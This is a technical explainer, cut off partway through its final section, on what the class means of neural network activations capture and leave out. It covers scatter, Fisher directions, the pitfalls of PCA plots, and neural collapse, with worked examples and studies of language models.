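# Class Means and Within-Class Variability in Neural Network Representations

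## What a class mean records and what it leaves out

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*. To study how a network represents something, researchers often collect many activations, group them by labels they already have (photographs of dogs and of cats, true and false sentences), and average each group. Each average is called a *class mean* or *centroid*. Researchers working on image classifiers, language models and brain recordings then measure distances between the means, look for lines and curves that run through them, classify new inputs by the nearest mean, or add the difference between two means to a language model's activations to change what it writes.

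Averaging reduces ten thousand vectors of 768 coordinates each to a single vector of 768 numbers, and this compression is much of its appeal. But the mean omits how the vectors scatter around it. Two classes whose means are a fixed distance apart may overlap almost entirely or hardly at all, depending on that scatter. The mean also omits how many samples were averaged.

### How labels make groups

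A pattern of activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron or artificial unit. In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) point out that in a brain even a single stimulus produces a cloud of points, because neurons respond a little differently on each trial. Grouping several stimuli under one label produces a larger cloud. For example, all the responses to dogs, across viewing angles, sizes and breeds, form one large cloud, and all the responses to cats form another.

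An artificial network usually has no trial-to-trial noise (the same image gives the same activation each time), so its cloud comes from the variety of inputs that share a label. In a language model, that variety comes from context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) defines the centroid of a token type, a word or piece of a word such as "October", as the mean activation over all its occurrences in a body of text. Each occurrence has its own activation at each layer because the network has mixed in information from the text before it.

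Within-class variation depends on the choice of labels as well as on the network, the layer and the inputs. If someone labels animal photographs by species, differences in viewing angle count as within-class variation. Relabelling the same photographs by viewing angle turns those into differences between classes, and differences between species become within-class variation.

### Mean, deviation and covariance

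The standard notation for image classifiers comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the $i$-th activation in class $c$, with $n$ activations in each of $C$ classes. The class mean $\mu_c$ averages over one class and the global mean $\mu_G$ over everything:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h_{i,c}, \qquad \mu_G = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \mu_c .$$

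The *deviation* of an activation is what remains after subtracting its class mean, $h_{i,c}-\mu_c$. Averaging the products of deviations gives the *within-class covariance*, and doing the same with the class means gives the *between-class covariance*:

$$\Sigma_W = \underset{i,c}{\mathrm{Ave}}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \underset{c}{\mathrm{Ave}}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

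A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives the variance in every direction. The variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the average squared distance from the mean.

The two matrices add up to the total covariance, $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$. This is the law of total variance, and it follows from writing an activation's deviation from the global mean as $h-\mu_G = (h-\mu_c)+(\mu_c-\mu_G)$. When we take the outer product of this deviation with itself and average over activations, the cross terms vanish because the deviations within each class average to zero. If the classes differ in size, each class must be weighted in proportion to its size. Dividing the trace of $\Sigma_B$ or $\Sigma_W$ by the trace of $\Sigma_T$ gives a *variance share*, the fraction of total scatter that lies between or within classes.

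A small example will serve for everything that follows. Two classes of equal size live in a plane, with means $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and both have the covariance

$$\Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each cloud is an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Its variance is 7 along the long axis, $(1,1)$, and 1 along the short axis, $(1,-1)$, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)=7+1=8$. The global mean is $(1,0)$ and each class mean lies one unit from it, so $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)=1$. The between-class share of the total variance is $1/9$.

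Within-class shares can be this large in real networks. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups language-model activations by the token that comes next and finds that 79 to 91% of the variance lies within these groups in nearly all the models it covers. In image classifiers, by contrast, the within-class share shrinks towards zero late in training, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues named *neural collapse*.

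### Scatter is not uncertainty about the mean

People who work with class means have to distinguish a class's location, its spread, and the uncertainty about its location. The mean gives the location, and the covariance describes the spread. The uncertainty concerns the gap between the sample mean, $\hat\mu$, and the mean $\mu$ that unlimited data would give.

Suppose the $n$ samples are independent. The error $\hat\mu-\mu$ is then the average of $n$ independent deviations, the products between different samples average out to zero, and what is left is $n$ equal terms divided by $n^2$:

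$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}.$$

The square root of this is the *standard error* of the mean. In the example, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=8$, so with eight samples per class, an estimated mean typically lies about one unit from the true one, which is half the gap between the classes. With 800 samples per class, the distance is about 0.1. The scatter is 8 in both cases, because more data makes an estimate of the covariance steadier but doesn't make the covariance itself smaller.

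Confusing the spread of a class with the uncertainty in its mean leads to mistakes in both directions. With 800 samples per class, the two means clearly differ, and a chart with standard errors as error bars would show two well-separated points. Yet a new input from one of these classes is still quite hard to assign to the right class, as the next calculation shows. Conversely, the mean of a widely scattered class can still be measured precisely with enough samples.

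The independence assumption may not hold in language data. A thousand activations from ten documents reflect shared topics and phrasing, so their mean is less certain than the formula gives for $n=1000$. Estimation error also inflates the measured distance between two class means.

### Placing a new input

The simplest way to use class means is to give a new activation $z$ the label of the closest one. This is the *nearest-class-mean classifier*. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, write the rule in two equivalent forms:

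$$\arg\min_c \lVert z-\hat\mu_c\rVert^2 \;=\; \arg\max_c \left\{\,2\hat\mu_c^\top z-\lVert\hat\mu_c\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The second follows from expanding the square and dropping $\lVert z\rVert^2$, which is the same for every class. It shows that the rule is linear, so the boundary between any two classes is a flat surface halfway between their means and perpendicular to the line joining them. The rule therefore depends only on where $z$ falls along the *difference of means*, here the vector $(2,0)$. In the example, the boundary is the line $x=1$, one unit from each mean, and the standard deviation in that direction is $\sqrt4=2$. If the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), the rule classifies about 69% of inputs correctly.

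Accuracy can improve without any change to the means, because the scatter is tilted. A point high on the $y$ axis probably got there along the ellipse's long axis and so has a large $x$ as well, whichever class it came from. A rule that allows for this needs a different notion of distance. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the scatter in that direction:

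$$D(z,\mu)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are both about 2.8 units from the origin in Euclidean distance. In Mahalanobis distance, $(2,2)$ is 1.1 away and $(2,-2)$ is 2.8 away, because $(2,2)$ lies along the long axis and $(2,-2)$ along the short one. The choice of distance can also change a point's label. The point $(2,2)$ is nearer to the second class in Euclidean distance (2 against 2.8) but nearer to the first in Mahalanobis distance (1.1 against 1.5).

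With a shared covariance, choosing the class at the smaller Mahalanobis distance amounts to projecting on one particular direction, the *Fisher direction*:

$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1).$$

The difference of means splits along the axes of the ellipse as $(2,0)=(1,1)+(1,-1)$. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides each piece by the variance along its axis, so the first piece shrinks sevenfold and the second is unchanged. Their sum is $(8/7,-6/7)$, which points the same way as $(4,-3)$. This direction maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the projected means to the projected variance within classes.

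| Direction of projection | Gap between projected means | Variance within each class | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| $(1,1)$, the long axis | 2 | 14 | 61% |
| $(1,0)$, the difference of means | 2 | 4 | 69% |
| $(1,-1)$, the short axis | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| $(4,-3)$, the Fisher direction | 8 | 28 | 78% |

The length of the direction vector affects the numbers in the middle columns but not the accuracies. For Gaussian classes of equal size with a shared covariance, no classifier does better than the Fisher direction, so the remaining errors, about 22%, come from overlap between the classes. When the covariances differ, people commonly put their average into the formula, but another classifier may then do better.

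The main reason to settle for 69% is that a covariance takes far more data to estimate than a mean. In 768 dimensions, a mean has 768 entries and a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct ones. With no more samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and practitioners have to add a small multiple of the identity matrix or reduce the number of dimensions first. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), which compares the activations of different kinds of text, has 100 sentences per class and fits its covariances in a space of 50 principal components, the directions of largest variance. A Fisher direction computed from a poor covariance estimate can easily do worse than the plain difference of means.

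### One number for separation

Researchers often want a single figure for how well two classes stand apart. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, introduced *class-distance normalized variance*, or CDNV, which compares scatter with the squared distance between means. Their formula has a factor of 2 in the denominator. Luthra and colleagues, with Galanti again among them, leave it out:

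$$V_{12}=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2},\qquad v_c=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c).$$

From here on, CDNV means this second version, without the 2, so values on the 2021 definition need doubling before comparison. Small values mean tight, well-separated classes. In the example, $V_{12}=(8+8)/4=4$ (it would be 2 on the older definition). For two classes of equal size, the between-class share equals $1/(1+2V_{12})$, so each can be computed from the other. In the example, this gives $1/9$ again.

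Because it uses the trace, CDNV counts scatter in every direction, including directions at right angles to the line between the means, where scatter can't push a point across the boundary of the nearest-class-mean rule. In a space with hundreds of dimensions that can be nearly all of it. *Directional CDNV* therefore keeps only the variance of a class along the line that joins the means:

$$\tilde V_{12}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_1u}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2},\qquad u=\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\lVert\mu_2-\mu_1\rVert}.$$

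In this example, directional CDNV is $4/4=1$. It measures scatter only along the difference of means, so a classifier that uses the Fisher direction can benefit from structure that this measure does not capture.

### How many directions the scatter fills

A trace of 8 could belong to a round cloud or to a thin needle. To tell them apart, people compute the *participation ratio* from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance, which are the variances along its principal axes:

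$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the participation ratio in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* as a soft count of the directions that matter. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix rank by one. The example's eigenvalues are 7 and 1, so its within-class participation ratio is $64/50=1.28$, which means the variation spans two dimensions but is effectively not much more than one-dimensional.

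Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained the same small language model, 768 dimensions wide, from eight random starts. The early layers had participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the five runs that converged and 30 to 46 in the three that did not.

Sample size affects this measure too, and the direction of the error depends on what one feeds in. For a cloud of raw activations, too few samples make the ratio too low. Under some simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues find that the naive estimate from $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded units obeys roughly

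$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} .$$

With a true value of 100, 200 inputs and 1,000 units, one would read off about 63. (They also derive a corrected estimator.)

The participation ratio of a set of class means tends to be overestimated. Oskin builds a table of token means by placing each token at one fixed position in a set of different contexts and averaging the state that enters a layer's feed-forward block. By the standard error formula, each mean carries noise equal to the within-token variance divided by the number of contexts. This noise usually points in many directions, so it adds apparent dimensions. If within-token variance were eight times the variance between tokens, as in the two-class example, noise would make up half the variance in a table built for a large vocabulary from eight contexts per token. Interpreting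 a participation ratio therefore requires knowing whether it describes raw activations, deviations or means, and how many samples went into each.

### When the means are equal

If two classes have the same mean, the difference of means is zero, and so is the Fisher direction, whatever the covariance. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a model's activations, proves that class means are all equal if and only if, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction (such as cross-entropy or squared error), no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant guess.

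One half of the proof shows that a linear predictor can't beat a constant guess when all the class means are equal. The predictor's average output over a class is its output at the class mean, so for a convex loss, its average loss over the class is at least its loss at the mean (Jensen's inequality). It therefore does no better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class mean. With equal means, it would then give the same output for every example. For the other half, *LEACE* shows that when a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the condition for a minimum implies that the class means are equal.

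So equal means do rule something out, but they leave room for classes that differ in other ways:

- The covariances may differ. If one class takes the values $-1$ and $1$ on some coordinate and another takes $-3$ and $3$, in equal proportions, both average to zero, and the absolute value separates them perfectly. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) builds this possibility into its model of activations by giving each hidden feature its own mean and its own variance in each class.
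- A class may consist of subgroups. Half of its members could lie around $(-3,0)$ and half around $(3,0)$, which puts the class mean at the origin, where the class has no members at all and another class may have all of its own.
- The shape may be curved. Points on a ring average to the hollow centre, and so do points on a larger ring around it.
- A few outliers may balance the rest. Let every member of one class score 0, and let nine in ten members of the other score 1 and the tenth score $-9$. The means agree, yet a cut at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly.

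The outlier case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the fraction of correct answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a later paper on concept removal, gives the same warning about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. In the outlier case, a linear score with equal class means has an AUROC of 0.9. The paper also notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover the label, so its tests include them.

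Adding the covariance to the description recovers only some of what the mean leaves out. A ring of radius 1 has the same mean and covariance as a round Gaussian blob with variance $\tfrac12$ along each axis. Anyone who suspects subgroups or rings has to look at the activations themselves.

### Why people subtract the global mean before taking cosines

Of the quantities defined so far, only the individual means change when the same vector is added to every activation. In the example, adding $(10,0)$ leaves the covariances, the accuracies and the CDNV unchanged. However, it does change the *cosine similarity* between the class means, which is the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin. Before the shift, the mean at $(0,0)$ has no direction, so the cosine is undefined. After the shift, the means are at $(10,0)$ and $(12,0)$ and the cosine is 1, the value for vectors that point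 in exactly the same direction. Subtracting the global mean puts the class means at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with a cosine of $-1$, whether or not the activations were shifted.

The offset is large in language models. Adler and colleagues computed centroids for the 1,000 most frequent token types and measured, at each layer, the distance from the origin to the centre of those centroids and the distance from that centre to a typical centroid.

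| Model and layer | Distance of the centre from the origin | Mean distance of a centroid from the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

By a rough calculation, if the ratio is 0.30 and two token types lie at the typical distance from the centre, displaced at right angles to each other and to the offset, their centred cosine is 0 but their cosine from the origin is about 0.92. If they instead lie on exactly opposite sides of the centre, still at right angles to the offset, their centred cosine is −1 but their cosine from the origin is still about 0.83. So at GPT-2's last layer, a raw cosine of 0.9 between two token means is close to what unrelated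 tokens would give.

Part of the problem comes from a few coordinates with much larger magnitudes than the rest. Adler and colleagues found that 10 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 25 of Gemma-2's 2,304 exceed fifteen times the typical magnitude at some layer. These coordinates have nearly the same value for every token, so subtracting the mean removes most of their influence.

After centring, the cosine depends on which activations were averaged to get the centre. Adler and colleagues average over token types, so "October" counts as much as "the". An average over all the positions in a text would be much closer to the common words. With only two classes of equal size, the centred means are always exactly opposite, so their cosine is $-1$ however little they differ.

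## Lines and curves drawn through class means

When labels have a natural order, such as days of the week or positions along a line of text, plots often show their class means lying along a line or a curve. Researchers usually make these plots with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. Many claims about how a language model represents a quantity rest on these plots.

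### From labelled activations to a plot

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already holds. The researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The rest of the procedure is typical:

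1. Label each token with its character count since the last line break, and record its activation at one layer (here the second).
2. Average all activations that share a count. This gives 150 means.
3. Subtract the average of the 150 means from each of them, and run PCA on the resulting table.
4. Plot the means on the first two or three components, and join them in the order of their labels.

The first six components accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 means. Along the first three, the means formed a curve that looked like a helix.

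In the notation of the previous section, the components are the eigenvectors of the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$, and component $k$ explains the share $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$ of its variance. The calculation doesn't use the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, so the plot looks the same whether each point is the mean of a tight cluster or of a cloud much wider than the whole curve.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

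The centred class means sum to zero, so each one is determined by the others. $C$ means therefore span at most $C-1$ dimensions, however wide the network is. Two means always lie on a line, and three always lie in a plane. PCA on six means gives at most five components with nonzero variance. If the six means were all equally far apart, with no order among them, each component would explain 20% of the variance, and a two-dimensional plot would still capture 40%.

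An ordered path raises these figures much further. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) analyses a point that takes every step in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the walk never settles into a plane. Yet its PCA plot is smooth. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to

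$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The first coordinate moves steadily from one end to the other while the second moves one way and then back, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. In the paper, a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

For a path of $n$ points whose steps are perpendicular and equally long, the variance explained by the $k$-th principal component is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\pi k/2n)$. With six points, the first component explains 64% of the variance and the second 17%. With 150 points, the first six components together explain 91%, close to the 95% for character counts. So a smooth, low-dimensional plot of ordered means shows that neighbouring labels have similar means, but it is weak evidence that the means follow a curve confined to a few dimensions.

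### Whether single activations lie near the line

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied the procedure to other ordered quantities in three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They tested the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number. For bracket depth and table column, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance among the means. Indentation usually needed two or three components to reach 90%, and table row needed one to four depending on the model. Order of magnitude needed four or five, and its means fell in no clear order.

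Bassi and Tomar point out that a high first-component share among the means is "necessary but not sufficient" for single tokens to lie near a line. The activations averaged into one mean may be widely scattered or form several separate groups.

Their bracket data show another way the share can mislead. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the rest, while the means for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. These comparisons use cosines between the means themselves, so part of the similarity may come from the offset that all activations share. If ten of eleven means coincided and one lay elsewhere, the first component would explain 100% of the variance without ordering the ten.

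An experiment on training order shows most clearly how widely activations can spread around their class means. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in Memory*, 2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six datasets one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different set of famous people, with every name replaced by a made-up alias. After the last stage, they asked the model about each alias, recorded the activation at the last token of the question, and averaged the activations for aliases from the same training stage.

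The first component explained 72% of the variance of the six centroids, and the second explained 10.4%. In the plane of these two components, the centroids lay along a slight curve in the order of training. But it captured only 1.13% of the variance of the token activations, and the six groups overlapped heavily.

The 72% is close to the 64% that six perpendicular steps would give, so the plot alone doesn't establish a common direction, but projecting the centroids onto the line from the fifth to the sixth does. If each stage had moved its centroid in a new perpendicular direction, the first five centroids would all have the same coordinate on that line. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that all six centroids were in order along it. The training-order lines from four separate fine-tuning runs, with different aliases, were also roughly parallel.

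The centroids can stay in order even when the groups become much harder to tell apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more epochs (passes through the data) on all six datasets shuffled together. The centroids moved closer together but kept their order, while a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the first stage from the last fell from above 90% to about 63% (guessing gives 50%).

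The variance share can also be much larger than 1%. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected 1,200 responses per character. They used another model to identify out-of-character responses, discarded those, and averaged the activations over all tokens of the rest. They computed separate means for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 means per model.

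Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these role means. The limit of $C-1$ doesn't explain this small number, since it is in the hundreds here. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the model's default assistant character near the reviewer and consultant end. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

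The 19.4 to 33.6% measures how much activations vary along the persona directions, and even this may include variation from sources other than persona. For example, a direction that separates poets from accountants in role-play may also separate a request for a verse from a request for a spreadsheet when the assistant is in its default character for both.

### Small variance and readable information

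A classifier can exceed 90% accuracy even when the plane of the centroids holds about 1% of the variance, because the variance share, like CDNV, counts scatter in directions that have no effect on a linear classifier.

Suppose two Gaussian classes of equal size have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and their means differ by 3 along only one of those directions. That direction accounts for 0.3% of the total variance, but a threshold halfway between the means classifies 93% of inputs correctly.

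The classifiers in the training-order study were *probes*, simple models that predict a label from an activation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained them on some aliases and tested them on others, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising names. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 50%. When PCA was run on all the activations instead of the six centroids, the first two components explained less than 7% and 6% of the variance, and early and late training data overlapped completely on them. The probe's direction separated the stages visibly better than the difference of means did, as one would expect when the scatter is uneven.

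A subspace built from means can leave out a good deal of information too. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied mathematics problems written in eleven languages, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one subspace from the eleven language means, which gives at most ten directions. For the other, they compared translations of the same problem. If $h_i^\ell$ is the activation for problem $i$ in language $\ell$, they computed

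$$R_i^\ell = h_i^\ell-\frac{1}{11}\sum_{t=1}^{11}h_i^t,$$

scaled each $R_i^\ell$ to length 1, and ran PCA on all of them. Subtracting the average over translations removes what is common to all versions of a problem, such as its topic. The eleven-mean limit doesn't apply, because every problem contributes its own differences.

Punglia and colleagues compared the two by taking the vector from one translation of a problem to another and measuring what fraction of its squared length lay inside each ten-dimensional subspace. They fitted the subspaces on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured on MGSM, a separate set of grade-school problems. They also removed each subspace from the MGSM activations and tested a language probe they had trained before the removal. As a control, they used the ten directions of largest variance that PCA finds without language labels.

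| Model | Captured by language means | Captured by translation differences | Probe accuracy after removing the means' subspace | Probe accuracy after removing the label-free directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 35.2% | 35.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 24.3% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 24.0% | 29.6% | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 32.8% | 39.5% | 33.7% | 29.1% |

The capture figures come from the middle layer where the means' subspace did worst, so they are lower than elsewhere in the network. Translation differences captured slightly more than the means at the same number of dimensions. Adding dimensions helped a lot. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share captured on held-out MATH problems rose from 47.9% with ten directions to 74.0% with 100. So translating a problem moves its activation in many directions outside the span of the eleven means. The label-free directions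 did surprisingly well, and in R1-Distill and GLM-Z1 they captured more than the language means.

When Punglia and colleagues trained a new probe after removing either subspace, it identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats a constant guess once all class means are equal, because removing all ten directions makes the eleven means equal only on the MATH problems used to compute them. The language means on the MGSM problems are slightly different from those on MATH, and the probe's accuracy implies that they still differed from one another outside the removed subspace.

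Bassi and Tomar took the first three components of the class means and replaced a token's coordinates on them with those of a token that had a different label. In Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the table-column probe's accuracy by 74 percentage points, from 92%, and the indentation probe's by 49 points, from 93%. Replacing coordinates on three random directions had almost no effect. The means' subspace therefore contains much of the information the original probes use, but a new probe might find the same information elsewhere.

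Random directions are also a weak control. Three random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space hold about 0.1% of the variance on average. In the language experiments, removing random directions left the old probe at 100% accuracy, while removing high-variance directions chosen without labels damaged it about as much as removing the means' subspace did. Bassi and Tomar's ablation in the number task also severely disrupted the probe, although the number means lay in no clear order. A large drop in accuracy after ablation therefore doesn't show that the means form a line. Bassi and Tomar also note that they tested what a probe can decode, not what the model writes.

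### Structure around each centroid

Instead of averaging over labels that someone chose in advance, one can look for groups in the activations and describe the scatter inside each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a *mixture of factor analyzers*. The method treats activations as draws from many Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation. An activation in region $k$ has the form

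$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid, the columns of $W_k$ are its main directions, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is leftover noise. The covariance of the region is $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. With ten directions per region, this needs far fewer numbers than a full covariance matrix.

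Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They started from groups found by K-means, a standard clustering method, then adjusted all the centroids and directions together to maximize the probability of the observed activations. The fitted model assigns a new activation a probability of belonging to each region.

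One region in Llama-3.1-8B contained uses of the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centroid made words such as "Museum", "Association" and "Championship" more likely. Within the region, moving in one direction made "Football" and "Hockey" more likely, while moving in another did the same for "Committee" and "Congress". Averaging the activations for all occurrences of "National" would locate the region but would not distinguish sports leagues from legislatures.

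Shafran and colleagues measured how much of an activation people could interpret by splitting it into parts and computing what fraction of the parts' total length came from interpretable parts. Their method scored 0.96. *Sparse autoencoders*, which write an activation as a sum of many directions from one fixed dictionary, scored 0.29. The gap is partly due to differences in how they scored the two methods. Students judged the within-region part by whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant members of the region lacked, while a language model judged whether existing descriptions of the autoencoder's directions fitted the text.

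A test on Gemma-2-2B gives better evidence that centroid and scatter carry different information. Shafran and colleagues looked for the components that control a given variable by changing them and checking whether the model's output changed accordingly. Centroids alone scored 86, 64 and 59 for the continent, language and country of a named entity, while the full method scored 86, 64 and 60. For a variable that tracks the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, removing the within-region directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%.

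### From a curve of means to a curve in the model

When class means lie on a curve, researchers often conclude that the model represents the quantity as a curve. If so, individual activations should lie near the curve, the model's computation should depend on position along it, and points on the curve between the means should correspond to intermediate values.

Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence on use. When they removed the subspace of the leading components from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced one count with another by changing an activation $a$ to

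$$a-\mu_{\text{original}}+\mu_c ,$$

which moves the activation to a different class mean while keeping its deviation. In a prompt whose last line held 42 characters, this changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six leading components was enough. PCA on the means could not have established this by itself.

The evidence on individual activations is weaker. Probes for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a typical error of five characters, so a probe can't reliably tell apart activations whose class means are neighbours on the curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares the activations of single tokens with an idealised helix for character count. In a model without further training, the helix explained 69% of their variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

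Training the activations to follow the helix raised the share of variance it explained to 93%, and the model then misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average. A version trained directly on line breaking did better, misplacing them by 4.6 characters, although the helix explained only 73% of its variance.

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points, so when there are few labels, it is most uncertain whether the parts of the curve between the means correspond to anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, drew such a curve through the means for the seven days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" and grouped the activations by the correct answer. When they moved an activation along the curve at layer 28 of 32,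 the model's answer shifted smoothly from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line between two means, the answer jumped between days that were not adjacent. They took this as evidence that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behavior.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the intervention at layer 2 of the same model, including on the same kind of question. At that layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They argue that the result at layer 28 is smooth because so little computation remains before the output that a gradual change in the activation passes almost directly into the answer probabilities.

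They also looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Adding a time of day to a sentence moved its activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, but a move of the same length in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

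Sentences that were ambiguous between two days gave activations near one day or the other, shifted towards the centre of the ring. The mean over all the evenly balanced sentences would have fallen between the two days, where there were few activations.

In ordinary web text, the scatter within each day was large, typically 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring means were 0.90 radii apart. About seven eighths of this variance came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues showed this by putting each day into the same piece of text and subtracting the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters rather than a filled ring.

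The case for seven separate states is not conclusive. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's output scores for the weekday names, and a region where small changes have little effect may not be one the model normally uses. Weekdays are also discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour for later work, and for those the space between the means may well be occupied.

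## Image classifiers whose within-class variation shrinks during training

The language-model activations described so far scatter widely around their class means, but in an image classifier trained for long enough, the scatter can shrink until each class is nearly a single point. Papyan and colleagues documented this effect, called neural collapse, in 2020. Later researchers have asked when it happens, whether it also occurs with new images, and how much information the remaining scatter holds.

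### Training past zero error

The last layer of a classifier turns an activation $h$ into one score per class, $w_c^\top h+b_c$, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, as computed from the scores. That probability is always below 1, so the loss stays above zero and training can continue even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call training beyond this point the *terminal phase*.

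They trained 480 networks from three architecture families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to a subset of ImageNet with 600 photographs in each of 1,000 categories. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs, with equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation (the common practice of randomly cropping or flipping training images). At intervals they passed the training images through the network and computed the class means and covariances of the last-layer activations. Four changes occurred together:

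- **Variability collapse.** The within-class covariance shrinks towards zero, so the activations converge to their class means.
- **Equal spacing.** The centred class means approach equal lengths, with equal angles between every pair.
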